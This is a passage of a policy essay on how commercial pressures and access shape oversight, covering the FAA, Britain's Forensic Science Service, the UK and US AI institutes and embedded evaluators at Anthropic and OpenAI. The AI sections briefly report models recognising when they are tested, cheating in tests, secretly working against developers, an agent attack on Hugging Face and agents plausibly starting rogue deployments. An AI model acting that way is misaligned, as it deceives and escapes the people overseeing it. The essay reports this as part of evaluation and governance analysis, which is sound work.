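Airlines also have a stronger interest in safety than many regulated companies have in preventing the harms they cause. A serious crash can ruin an airline, so it shares much of its passengers' interest in safety. But when an inspection is overdue, the airline has a more immediate interest in keeping the aircraft in service, and most overdue inspections will not lead to a crash.

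Scovel also supported voluntary disclosure, as long as the FAA enforced the conditions. The FAA had accepted repeated reports from Southwest without making sure that the airline had fixed the underlying problem, and Southwest later missed the same fuselage inspections on three more aircraft. If Boutris was right about why Southwest checked its records in March 2007, the airline's disclosure owed as much to the prospect of a strict inspector as to trust. Stimpson's panel also wanted to keep the disclosure programmes, as well as the FAA's power to ground any aircraft that violated a directive, without first having to prove that the aircraft was dangerous.

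The panel also warned against using the number of disclosures as a performance measure. That number depends on both how many problems there are and what share of them people report. An airline that reports 90 per cent of its 100 problems files 90 reports, and so does an airline that reports 10 per cent of its 900 problems. A target for fewer reports would encourage staff to keep quiet, and a target for more would produce trivial ones.

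The accident record is the strongest argument for partnership. At the 2008 hearing, the Republican congressman John Mica pointed out that nobody had died in a large airliner in the United States since November 2001, although a smaller regional jet had crashed in Kentucky in 2006. Another regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. There was then no major passenger airline disaster in the country for almost 16 years, until a jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67. A regulator controlled by the industry in all its work would be very unlikely to achieve such a record. But better engines, cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, and nobody can say how much was due to voluntary reporting. The domestic figures also leave out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in crashes of an aircraft model that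 the FAA had certified.

### Certification since 2020

Congress changed the rules on delegation in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at large aircraft makers. Those employees may contact the agency directly, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, whereas the earlier rules had let Boeing's representatives stay silent.

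*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports the inspector general's judgement two months later that "much work remains". In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The failure was in manufacturing, not design approval, so it is not a direct test of the new law, but the FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production and putting more inspectors in its factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing employees resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, work it had taken back after the crashes and later production faults.

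The federal database of inspectors general's reports still lists as open two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation's inspector general made in 2021. One is for the FAA to update its rule on new versions of old designs so that it deals properly with new technology and with exemptions from current standards. The other is for written procedures and better records in the group that evaluates pilot training and flight operations. The recommendations on the independence of Boeing's representatives are no longer listed as open, which normally means that the inspector general has accepted the FAA's response. The obvious way to find out whether those representatives now feel free to deliver bad news would be to repeat the 2016 survey and publish the result.

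## The closure of Britain's Forensic Science Service

The Forensic Science Service (FSS) was the public laboratory that police forces in England and Wales had always used. Its scientists examined blood, drugs, fibres and other traces of crime and told the courts what they meant. Police forces were eventually able to choose other laboratories, which put the FSS under direct pressure on price. Airlines, by contrast, could complain about an FAA inspector's decision but could not switch to another regulator. Between 1991 and 2005 ministers changed the FSS's legal form three times to make it more businesslike, and in 2012 they closed it.

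### From state laboratory to company

Until 1990 the FSS was the only significant forensic provider in England and Wales. *A Market History of the United Kingdom's Forensic Science Service* (Maguire, Houck and Speaker, 2012) describes the faults of the old arrangement. Government grants and police contributions funded the laboratories, nobody could tell what a test cost, and large forces paid a lot even if they rarely submitted anything. The police complained about delays, and the laboratories complained that the police could not predict how much work they would send. Each change in the FSS's status brought new measures and a more demanding customer.

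| Years | Legal form | Main measures | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1991 | Home Office laboratories | No price for each test | Police forces, with central government sharing the bill |
| 1991–1999 | Executive agency of the Home Office | Costs recovered through charges, cost per unit of output, days per case | Police forces, paying by the item or the hour |
| 1999–2005 | Trading fund, a public body that lives on its own sales | Return on capital, days per case, customer satisfaction | Police forces, increasingly buying elsewhere |
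| 2005–2012 | Government-owned company | Sales against costs, share of each tender | Groups of police forces buying by tender |

The National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003) describes how the FSS worked as a trading fund. The FSS charged £195 to search an item for body fluids and £110 an hour to attend a crime scene, and more than 90 per cent of its income came from the police. In 2001–02 it earned a 12.9 per cent return on capital against a target of 10 per cent, but took an average of 35 days per case against a target of 24. None of its targets measured whether its conclusions were right. The closest were targets to keep its quality accreditation and to get half of its reporting scientists individually accredited. The FSS did not normally hear whether a suspect had been convicted or acquitted, so it had little idea how much its work contributed to justice. It surveyed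 the police to measure customer satisfaction, although judges, defendants and victims also relied on its work.

The FSS had a research target as well as commercial ones, and it evidently kept up its research. In its last eight months as a trading fund, it had to invest 10 per cent of turnover in development, and Forensic Science Service's *Trading Fund Final Report and Accounts* (2006) reports that it invested 13.3 per cent, or roughly £14 million. Some of the money went on products to sell abroad, such as a kit for extracting data from mobile phones. The FSS met 13 of its 15 targets, and the two it missed were both for speed.

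The home secretary, Blunkett (2003), worried that if the FSS kept losing customers, poor trading could force it to cut research and staff. He planned to make it a government-owned company and then bring in private partners. It became a company in December 2005 but never got any private partners.

### How the police bought tests

Once each test had a price, police forces could compare suppliers. Maguire and colleagues describe forces showing the FSS's price list to its competitors and asking for quotes, especially for standardised work such as DNA profiling. A 1999 law then required police authorities to seek "Best Value" through competitive tenders. The aim was to have several suppliers, so the FSS, which started with nearly the whole market, could only lose work, however good its bids were. In 2008 new procurement rules divided forensic science into work packages and fixed the service and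 quality required for each, which left suppliers to compete on price.

By 2014 the national purchasing framework had 13 categories, such as drugs, footwear and DNA, each with multiple codes for individual tasks. According to the National Audit Office report *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (2014), officials monitored prices, capacity and accreditation, and their measures of "quality" included turnaround times. They had no data on how much suppliers spent on research or how many qualified forensic scientists there were.

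When police forces buy each type of test separately, laboratories find it hard to keep offering the rare ones. Suppose a fibre unit costs £400,000 a year to staff and equip, and examines 400 cases at £1,000 each. If the police send only 200 cases, the unit has to charge £2,000 per case to cover its costs, and at that price they will probably send fewer still. A laboratory that does every kind of test can cover the shortfall with profits from DNA profiling, unless a rival with no fibre unit offers DNA profiling for less.

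### The reasons for closure

In December 2010 the Home Office minister James Brokenshire announced that the FSS was losing about £2 million a month and would run out of cash as early as January. A £50 million grant to restructure it had not solved the problem. In his written statement, *Forensic science*, Brokenshire blamed a cost base far above that of its rivals and predicted that police spending on outside laboratories would keep falling. He hoped that competition would lower prices and shorten turnaround times. In the Home Office's *The Forensic Science Service* (2011), the government said the market had already produced faster results, lower prices and higher quality standards.

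The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee objected that the £2 million figure was "not the full story", because the average monthly loss over the past year was lower and the company expected savings from its restructuring. The Home Office replied that losses had run at about £2 million a month for the nine months before the decision. An opposition MP later put the loss nearer £1 million a month, according to Hansard's *Forensic Science Service Debate* (2012). Even a loss of £1 million a month would have come to £12 million a year, so the FSS needed either a lasting subsidy or much lower costs.

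The claim about prices is credible, since suppliers later complained that prices had fallen too far. Competition's effect on speed is harder to judge. The time taken to process a suspect's DNA sample for the national database fell from 350 days in March 1997 to five days by 2002, but the FSS still did 83 per cent of that work then, and the government was spending heavily to expand the database. The FSS's turnaround time for other casework fell from 45 days in 1991–92 to 26 in 1999–2000, then lengthened again as demand rose.

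### After 2012

According to the National Audit Office, police spending on outside laboratories fell from £104 million in 2012–13 to an estimated £81 million in 2014–15, while spending on forces' own laboratories rose from £113 million to £122 million. A shift to in-house work can therefore explain at most about £9 million of the £23 million fall, or two-fifths. Budgets and recorded crime were also shrinking, and forces had stopped ordering every possible test on a sample.

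Moving work into police laboratories had its own risks. Private firms had to be accredited to the international laboratory standard, ISO 17025, before they could sell through the framework. Many police laboratories were not accredited, and the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards, had no legal power to make them comply. The police laboratories also belonged to one side of the case. UK Parliament's *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system* (2013) records the Commons committee's warning that without a proper strategy the justice system might fail to convict criminals or meet victims' needs.

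Six years later, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* (2019) called both the quality and the delivery of forensic science "inadequate", and quoted the regulator's fear that it was "lurching from crisis to crisis". One supplier, Key Forensic Services, had gone into administration and found a buyer in 2018. A larger one, Cellmark, got into financial trouble in 2024, and its competitor Eurofins bought it that August. In the same committee's *Forensic science* (2025), Mark Pearse, a director of both Cellmark and Eurofins' forensic business, told peers that Cellmark had failed because Covid had changed the pattern of work and "toxic" prices in old contracts no longer covered its costs.

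Pearse estimated that the market had grown from £60–65 million in 2019 to £100–110 million, mainly because suppliers had negotiated higher prices. His two companies had a combined turnover of about £90 million, some of it from outside policing. The FSS had held over 90 per cent of the market in 2002, so after two decades of competition a private supplier was nearly as dominant as the public one had been. Sims, in *House of Lords Committee describes "collapsing" forensic science system*, reports that another Lords report in February 2026 called the market "near-monopolised, dysfunctional and fragile". The government responded in April, and Miller (2026), in the barristers' chambers review *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*, found the response lacklustre.

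### Ten thousand doubtful results

In January 2017 Randox Testing Services, a private toxicology laboratory in Manchester, investigated an anomaly in a forensic report and told the police that someone had manipulated the laboratory's quality-control data. Staff had passed results to the justice system instead of repeating the analysis, according to Chemistry World's *Thousands of criminal cases may have to be revisited*. That November the National Police Chiefs' Council (2017) announced that the manipulation might have affected more than 10,000 cases in 42 police force areas. Three-quarters of these were traffic offences such as drug-driving, and the rest included sexual offences, violent crime and unexplained deaths. Chemistry World (2018) reported that by late 2018 courts had overturned more than 40 drug-driving convictions and police had dropped more than 50 investigations.

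No court has tested the allegations. *Regulator's Notification* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024) records that Greater Manchester Police ended its investigation of seven suspects in November 2024, citing an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of money to analyse them.

Nobody has shown that competitive pressure motivated the manipulation, although a laboratory that sells a test at a fixed price loses money whenever it has to repeat one. The manipulation may have begun at Trimega, an earlier commercial firm that served the family courts and not the police, so police tendering cannot explain what happened there. Toxicology is also a large and viable line of business, unlike the rare tests that suppliers struggle to fund.

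The Randox case is better evidence that accreditation can give false assurance. Randox Testing Services said that numerous audits by the accreditation agency had missed the manipulation, as had other laboratories and defence experts. The company has an interest in stressing how hard the manipulation was to spot, but the number of affected cases suggests that the outside checks were weak. The police later sent about 4,000 samples for retesting. Routinely rechecking a few samples each year might have exposed the problem much earlier.

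### Rare tests, whole cases and research

The prediction that evaluating bodies under cost pressure will narrow their scope fits the rare tests best. These tests, which the trade calls "marks and traces", include fibres, glass, paint, footwear and gunshot residue. They make up about 4 per cent of Eurofins' forensic work and 1 per cent of Key's, and both companies lose money on them. Pearse said that raising the price had reduced demand further.

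The way police wrote contracts affected these tests as much as competition did. Key's managing director, Des Vanhinsbergh, told the same House of Lords Science and Technology Committee hearing that his company had kept the tests largely because many forces would not let it bid for profitable biology work without them. Forces then separated the two, putting all the marks and traces services in one lot in the next tender. Key could not bid for that lot because it did not offer every service in it, and it now expects to lose experts in glass, footwear and gunshot residue.

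Both men have an interest in higher prices, but the Commons committee had already concluded in 2011 that complex, interpretive work was unprofitable under police procurement. ITV News' *Reporting the case is my biggest regret* (2026) reports that the Lords now think footprint and fibre skills could disappear. Pearse said none had disappeared by November 2025 and rejected a suggestion that toxicology and blood-pattern analysis were in danger. Some of the decline is due to technical progress, since police now use DNA, fingerprints and CCTV to solve many burglaries that once depended on glass or fibres. But police still consider the older methods crucial in some murder and terrorism cases.

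Splitting the work into tests also made it harder to see a case as a whole. A DNA profile can show whose blood is on a jacket, but a scientist has to consider other evidence to work out how it got there. In 2005 the FSS met a target to assign a case officer to every case. According to Pearse, just after the FSS closed, police typically ordered specific tests on a limited number of items and asked for nothing more. He thinks this has improved because the police units that handle submissions now discuss more cases with the scientists. The Commons committee feared that forces were also sending evidence from one crime to several laboratories, but the government replied that this was rare, and a senior prosecutor saw no practical problem. There seems to be no count of how many cases suffered because the work was split up.

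The evidence on research is mixed. Research Professional News' *Peers urge reform to boost forensic science R&D* (2019) quotes the Lords' view that forensic research was "under-resourced, uncoordinated". Yet Eurofins has invested £50 million in buildings and equipment since 2020 and has more than 50 research projects, while Key spends about a tenth of its revenue on research. Companies struggle to fund work that the police may not buy. Eurofins developed a way to recover DNA from fired cartridges that raised the success rate from 4 to 54 per cent. Two customers were expected to spend about £1 million a year on it but spent £10,000 in 2024.

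### What the market did not cause

Police budgets would have shrunk after 2010 whoever owned the laboratories, so a public laboratory would also have had to make cuts. Forensic institutes across Europe have backlogs, according to Pearse. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, which is public and well funded, overspent its €114 million budget last year. Private laboratories can evidently work alongside a strong public one, since Eurofins, a private company, does two-thirds of the DNA profiling for Dutch police and courts. Police forces do most digital forensic work themselves, so the market is not the main cause of England's backlog of more than 20,000 digital devices.

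In 2011 the Commons committee found no evidence that private laboratories would be less impartial than the FSS. The larger imbalance may be between what the prosecution and the defence can pay experts. Pearse testified that prosecutors pay more than £130 an hour for help preparing a case for court, while legal aid pays the defence's expert £83. Key has given up defence work because it did not pay.

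Scotland would be the natural comparison because forensic science is still a public service there. Pearse, who runs the largest private supplier in England and Wales, thinks the Scottish system is better at getting scientists and investigators to plan a case together, though he also sees problems with it. A study of similar crimes under the two systems could show how much that planning helps.

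## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Police forces could move their work from the Forensic Science Service to a cheaper laboratory. The two main government bodies that test AI models, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are publicly funded and do not compete on price. But AI companies can also withhold work from them, because neither has the legal power to demand a model.

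### Mandates and budgets

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, states its mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the priorities they announced: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

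In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute described itself as a research organisation designed "like a startup in the government". It had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. It tests models before and after release, and studies whether AI systems behave as intended and how people could control any that do not. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Computer Weekly reports that Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that any replacement would need 12 months to get going, or "three generations of frontier AI models".

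CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

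CAISI's mandate appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign systems. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Some bills in Congress would also have it license private evaluators. The mandate makes one small office responsible for both testing the companies' systems and advocating for the companies, though it does not call developers "customers", the term the FAA once used for airlines.

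Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a base figure of $11 million, and the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. The highest of these figures is about a sixth of AISI's budget. NIST does not list CAISI's staff separately from the 93 posts in its whole AI programme, but it asked Congress for 34 more posts to expand CAISI.

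### What officials count

| Kind of measure | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Over 30 models tested in two years, no known target | Published test reports, with a yearly target |
| Speed | None known | None known, although NIST wants "rapid" tests |
| Cost per test | None known | None known |
| Satisfaction of developers or government departments | None known | None known |
| Quality of research | None known | None known |
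| Flaws found and fixed | "Dozens" of vulnerabilities found, no known count of fixes | None known |

Only CAISI has a clear commercial metric. NIST asked for an extra $16 million to bring CAISI's budget to $27 million, and in return offered a single performance measure, the number of reports CAISI publishes from rapid testing of frontier models. With the money, CAISI would publish 8 reports in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with 4 a year, rising to 5, without it.

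This is a mild throughput target. NIST attached no penalty for missing it, whereas English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times. AI was the only programme NIST proposed to expand in a request that would cut its total budget by more than half, so a number that Congress could easily picture probably helped.

If CAISI's budget stayed at $27 million while its output rose from eight reports in 2027 to 12 in 2029, its cost per report would fall from $3.4 million to $2.3 million. That would look like growing efficiency, although some of the money pays for other research. NIST proposed no way to check whether the reports would remain as thorough.

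CAISI could also meet the target by testing whichever models are easiest to obtain. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so CAISI needs no permission to test one. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists three evaluations that CAISI had published by late August, all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, a preliminary one of Kimi K3. One more like these would bring the total to four, the target if CAISI gets no extra money, and CAISI would not have had to report on any American model. The Wilson Center took these publications as evidence of a working evaluation programme, but found no public record of how federal agencies use the results.

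AISI's figures describe what it has done and do not appear to be targets. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) counts over 30 models since November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ministers may have set AISI targets that are not widely known. But no commercial target is documented, so there is no good reason to blame one if the institute turns out to be lenient or hurried.

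### Access by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that those three companies signed agreements in May 2026, and that CAISI had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover research and evaluations before release, according to the official announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

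AISI has similar arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and relies on developers' goodwill for early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this way of working is under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

Neither institute depends on developers for money, but access can influence an examiner much as a fee can. Leniency is the safer course for an institute, as it is for the officials in Prendergast's model. An institute that embarrasses a developer risks losing early access to its next model, while one that misses a flaw may never hear about it. Private evaluators face the same risk. But a company that shut out a government tester would have to explain why, and American agreements have grown from two to five, which suggests that developers see advantages in taking part.

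AISI has another problem, because most of the models it wants to examine belong to American companies. According to the Wilson Center, in June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to one of Anthropic's most powerful models for people outside the United States. It isn't clear whether this interrupted any British testing, but a similar restriction could deny AISI access even if the developer wanted to help.

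Early access also gives an institute no power over a model's release. The MP Anneliese Dodds, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, complained that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Even if AISI had tested for this problem and found it, it could only have warned the company and ministers.

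### Thirty days before release

Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026. An early outline asked developers to give the government access to their models for 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). He called off the signing, explaining that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). The delay reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed a version that shortened the access period to 30 days.

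*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for access for "up to" 30 days, so a developer who offered only three would still comply. The period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a group meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, and the public may not get the model until later. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order does not name CAISI, although officials had to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they designed the review. The order also does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

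Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would leave testers about 21 working days instead of 64, if they used all of it. The effect depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If each day of testing had a one in ten chance of exposing any given flaw that was still hidden, testers would miss 11 per cent of flaws in 21 days and almost none in 64. If the daily chance were one in forty, they would miss 59 per cent in 21 days and 20 per cent in 64. The cut would therefore do little harm to familiar tests but could do a lot to a search for an unfamiliar danger.

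Neither institute seems to have published how long its tests last, so outsiders can't check whether the work is rushed or whether findings come mostly at the end. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can send the application back, but under the June order a developer can release its model after the 30 days even if the testers haven't finished.

Officials completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not make it public, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump to ask for its release. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to know the standards and how the process worked. They also warned that sharing the framework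 only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers and encourage regulatory capture.

### What the institutes publish

In June 2026, reports emerged that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd urged the White House to let it continue (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help researchers and that businesses had learned from them about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

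That is too sweeping, because later entries on NIST's list of CAISI news include guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, and an entry about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. The instruction either did not cover this work or did not last. The more striking gap is in reports on American models. In late 2024, under its original name, CAISI published the results of pre-release tests of American models that it had run jointly with AISI. Since it became CAISI, all the models named on the list have been Chinese.

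CAISI is therefore most critical in public of companies whose cooperation it doesn't need. This fits the prediction of leniency, but there are other explanations. Its mandate requires it to look for weaknesses in rival countries' systems, and a tester may have good reason to keep quiet about a flaw that a developer has not yet fixed. It would be better to compare American models that anyone can download with American models that CAISI can test only by agreement, since political loyalties would be the same for both.

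AISI presented aggregated results in its main public survey, the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The government acknowledged in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that every system tested remained vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards. This finding would be unwelcome to any developer, but aggregating the results let each one suppose that another developer had performed worst.

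There seems to be no public case of either institute publishing a finding about an American developer's model over that developer's objections. Developers may fix what the testers find and have nothing left to object to, or the institutes may avoid such disputes, and outsiders cannot tell which. Parliament has also had trouble getting information. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

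### Metrics, legal powers and politics

A commercial metric, a lack of legal power or political pressure could each make an institute hurried or reluctant to publish. Comparing the two institutes helps to separate these causes. Only CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing. A lack of legal power cannot explain this difference, because neither institute can compel access. CAISI's throughput target cannot explain it either, because it rewards publishing more.

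Political direction fits much better. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him before he had finished the formalities of joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear what the arrangement has changed. Critics feared that the White House might politicise safety decisions and that CAISI's findings could be muted in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer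 to the president might bring CAISI more money.

The shorter review period has a more mixed origin. Trump made the decision, but companies had complained first. They went over the heads of the people who would do the testing, much as Southwest's managers went over the head of an FAA inspector. So dissatisfied companies influenced the terms of their own examination even though there was no formal satisfaction score. Trump was concerned about the speed of the American AI industry, and he set no target for how many models the testers should examine.

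Politicians have also influenced what the institutes study more than cost has. British ministers chose AISI's focus on security in 2025, and CAISI's focus on "demonstrable" risks could discourage work on dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. Still, AISI continues to fund open-ended research on controlling AI systems, and CAISI has written about how models cheat in tests. This work is evidence against the prediction that evaluators narrow their scope to cheap, standard tests, but it is weak evidence in AISI's case because AISI's budget is growing. Both institutes also test models directly, contrary to the prediction that evaluators will examine paperwork instead of the product.

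### The case for cooperation

Officials defend voluntary testing by arguing that it finds problems while developers can still fix them. Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's AI minister, made this argument in UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that working with industry had "improved AI model security". The AI Security Institute adds that close collaboration gives it "privileged access" to how companies develop their models and lets it support their safety decisions. A law that only required companies to hand over a finished model might produce less information. In the United States, Fall said that the May 2026 agreements would help CAISI expand its work in the public interest.

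This argument is strongest for flaws that developers also want to fix. A company about to release a model has good reason to find out whether criminals could disable its safeguards, so its satisfaction with the tester is fairly good evidence that the testing is useful. The Trends Report's finding that safeguards are improving is consistent with this, although nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from AISI's tests. The company's interests differ more from the public's when a finding would delay a profitable release. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could mean that CAISI is a useful examiner or an undemanding one.

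The FAA's cooperation with airlines was backed by its power to ground an aircraft. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power, and only legislators could give it to them. However, the institutes could ask developers for permission to publish the length of each test and the kind of access they had, which would reveal few commercial secrets.

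## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluators depend on developers for access, as AISI and CAISI do, but they have less protection, because a company that stops working with a small nonprofit may not have to explain its decision to anyone. No major private evaluator appears to have a target for volume or cost. The developer's goodwill is the closest thing they have to a commercial metric, because a developer does not have to invite back an evaluator whose work it dislikes.

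In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their offices with nearly the same access as employees. The terms they then agreed to and the reports published so far give some evidence on whether evaluators in this position become lenient or narrow their scope.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

The best documented evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. AISI also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant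 free tokens".

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. That is several times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may pay it out over several years. An evaluator with this much money from other sources doesn't need a developer's approval to stay funded, but it would still have trouble doing its work without the developer's models and data.

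Other evaluators specialise in different areas, and some sell products. Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Transluce investigates how AI agents behave and makes software for analysing them. SecureBio works on biological risks. Goodfire, a company, studies what happens inside a model as it runs.

Donations also depend partly on the AI industry's fortunes. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of this money depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. If donors' wealth is invested in AI companies, a finding that damaged those companies could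 eventually leave less money for evaluators. But this is a much weaker pressure than a client's fee, because one report is unlikely to change a large company's value for long, and someone who donates to AI safety research presumably wants it to find problems.

### Testing before September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise during that period. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests is a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere. In Apollo's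 view, tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Early in 2026 METR tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work, and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made one that was hard to shut down.

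The companies could not veto that report, though earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval. Each company could still choose which private information about itself to release, and could leave the project at any time without METR announcing it.

### The pledges of September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the arrangement to government supervisors sometimes working alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day.

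Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with banking because a bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

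The point about authority is hard to answer. The point about social ties is also fair, although accountancy has many more qualified people to choose from than AI evaluation does. Excluding every evaluator with friends at a frontier developer might leave few people who understand what they are examining.

### Five conditions and a contract

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five requirements:

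1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
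4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, and funding should continue even after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories cited AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. One example of adoption was METR's project of early 2026, but the standard, at least as METR applied it then, did not prevent companies from withdrawing silently.

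Some signatories lead organisations that stand to win this kind of work, so they have an interest in the terms, but the conditions also restrict them, especially the ban on other business with developers. The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. However, a developer can achieve much the same result as conditional payment by not renewing the contract, without giving a reason. The fourth condition is therefore as important as the first, and harder to meet, because somebody other than the developer would probably have to guarantee the money.

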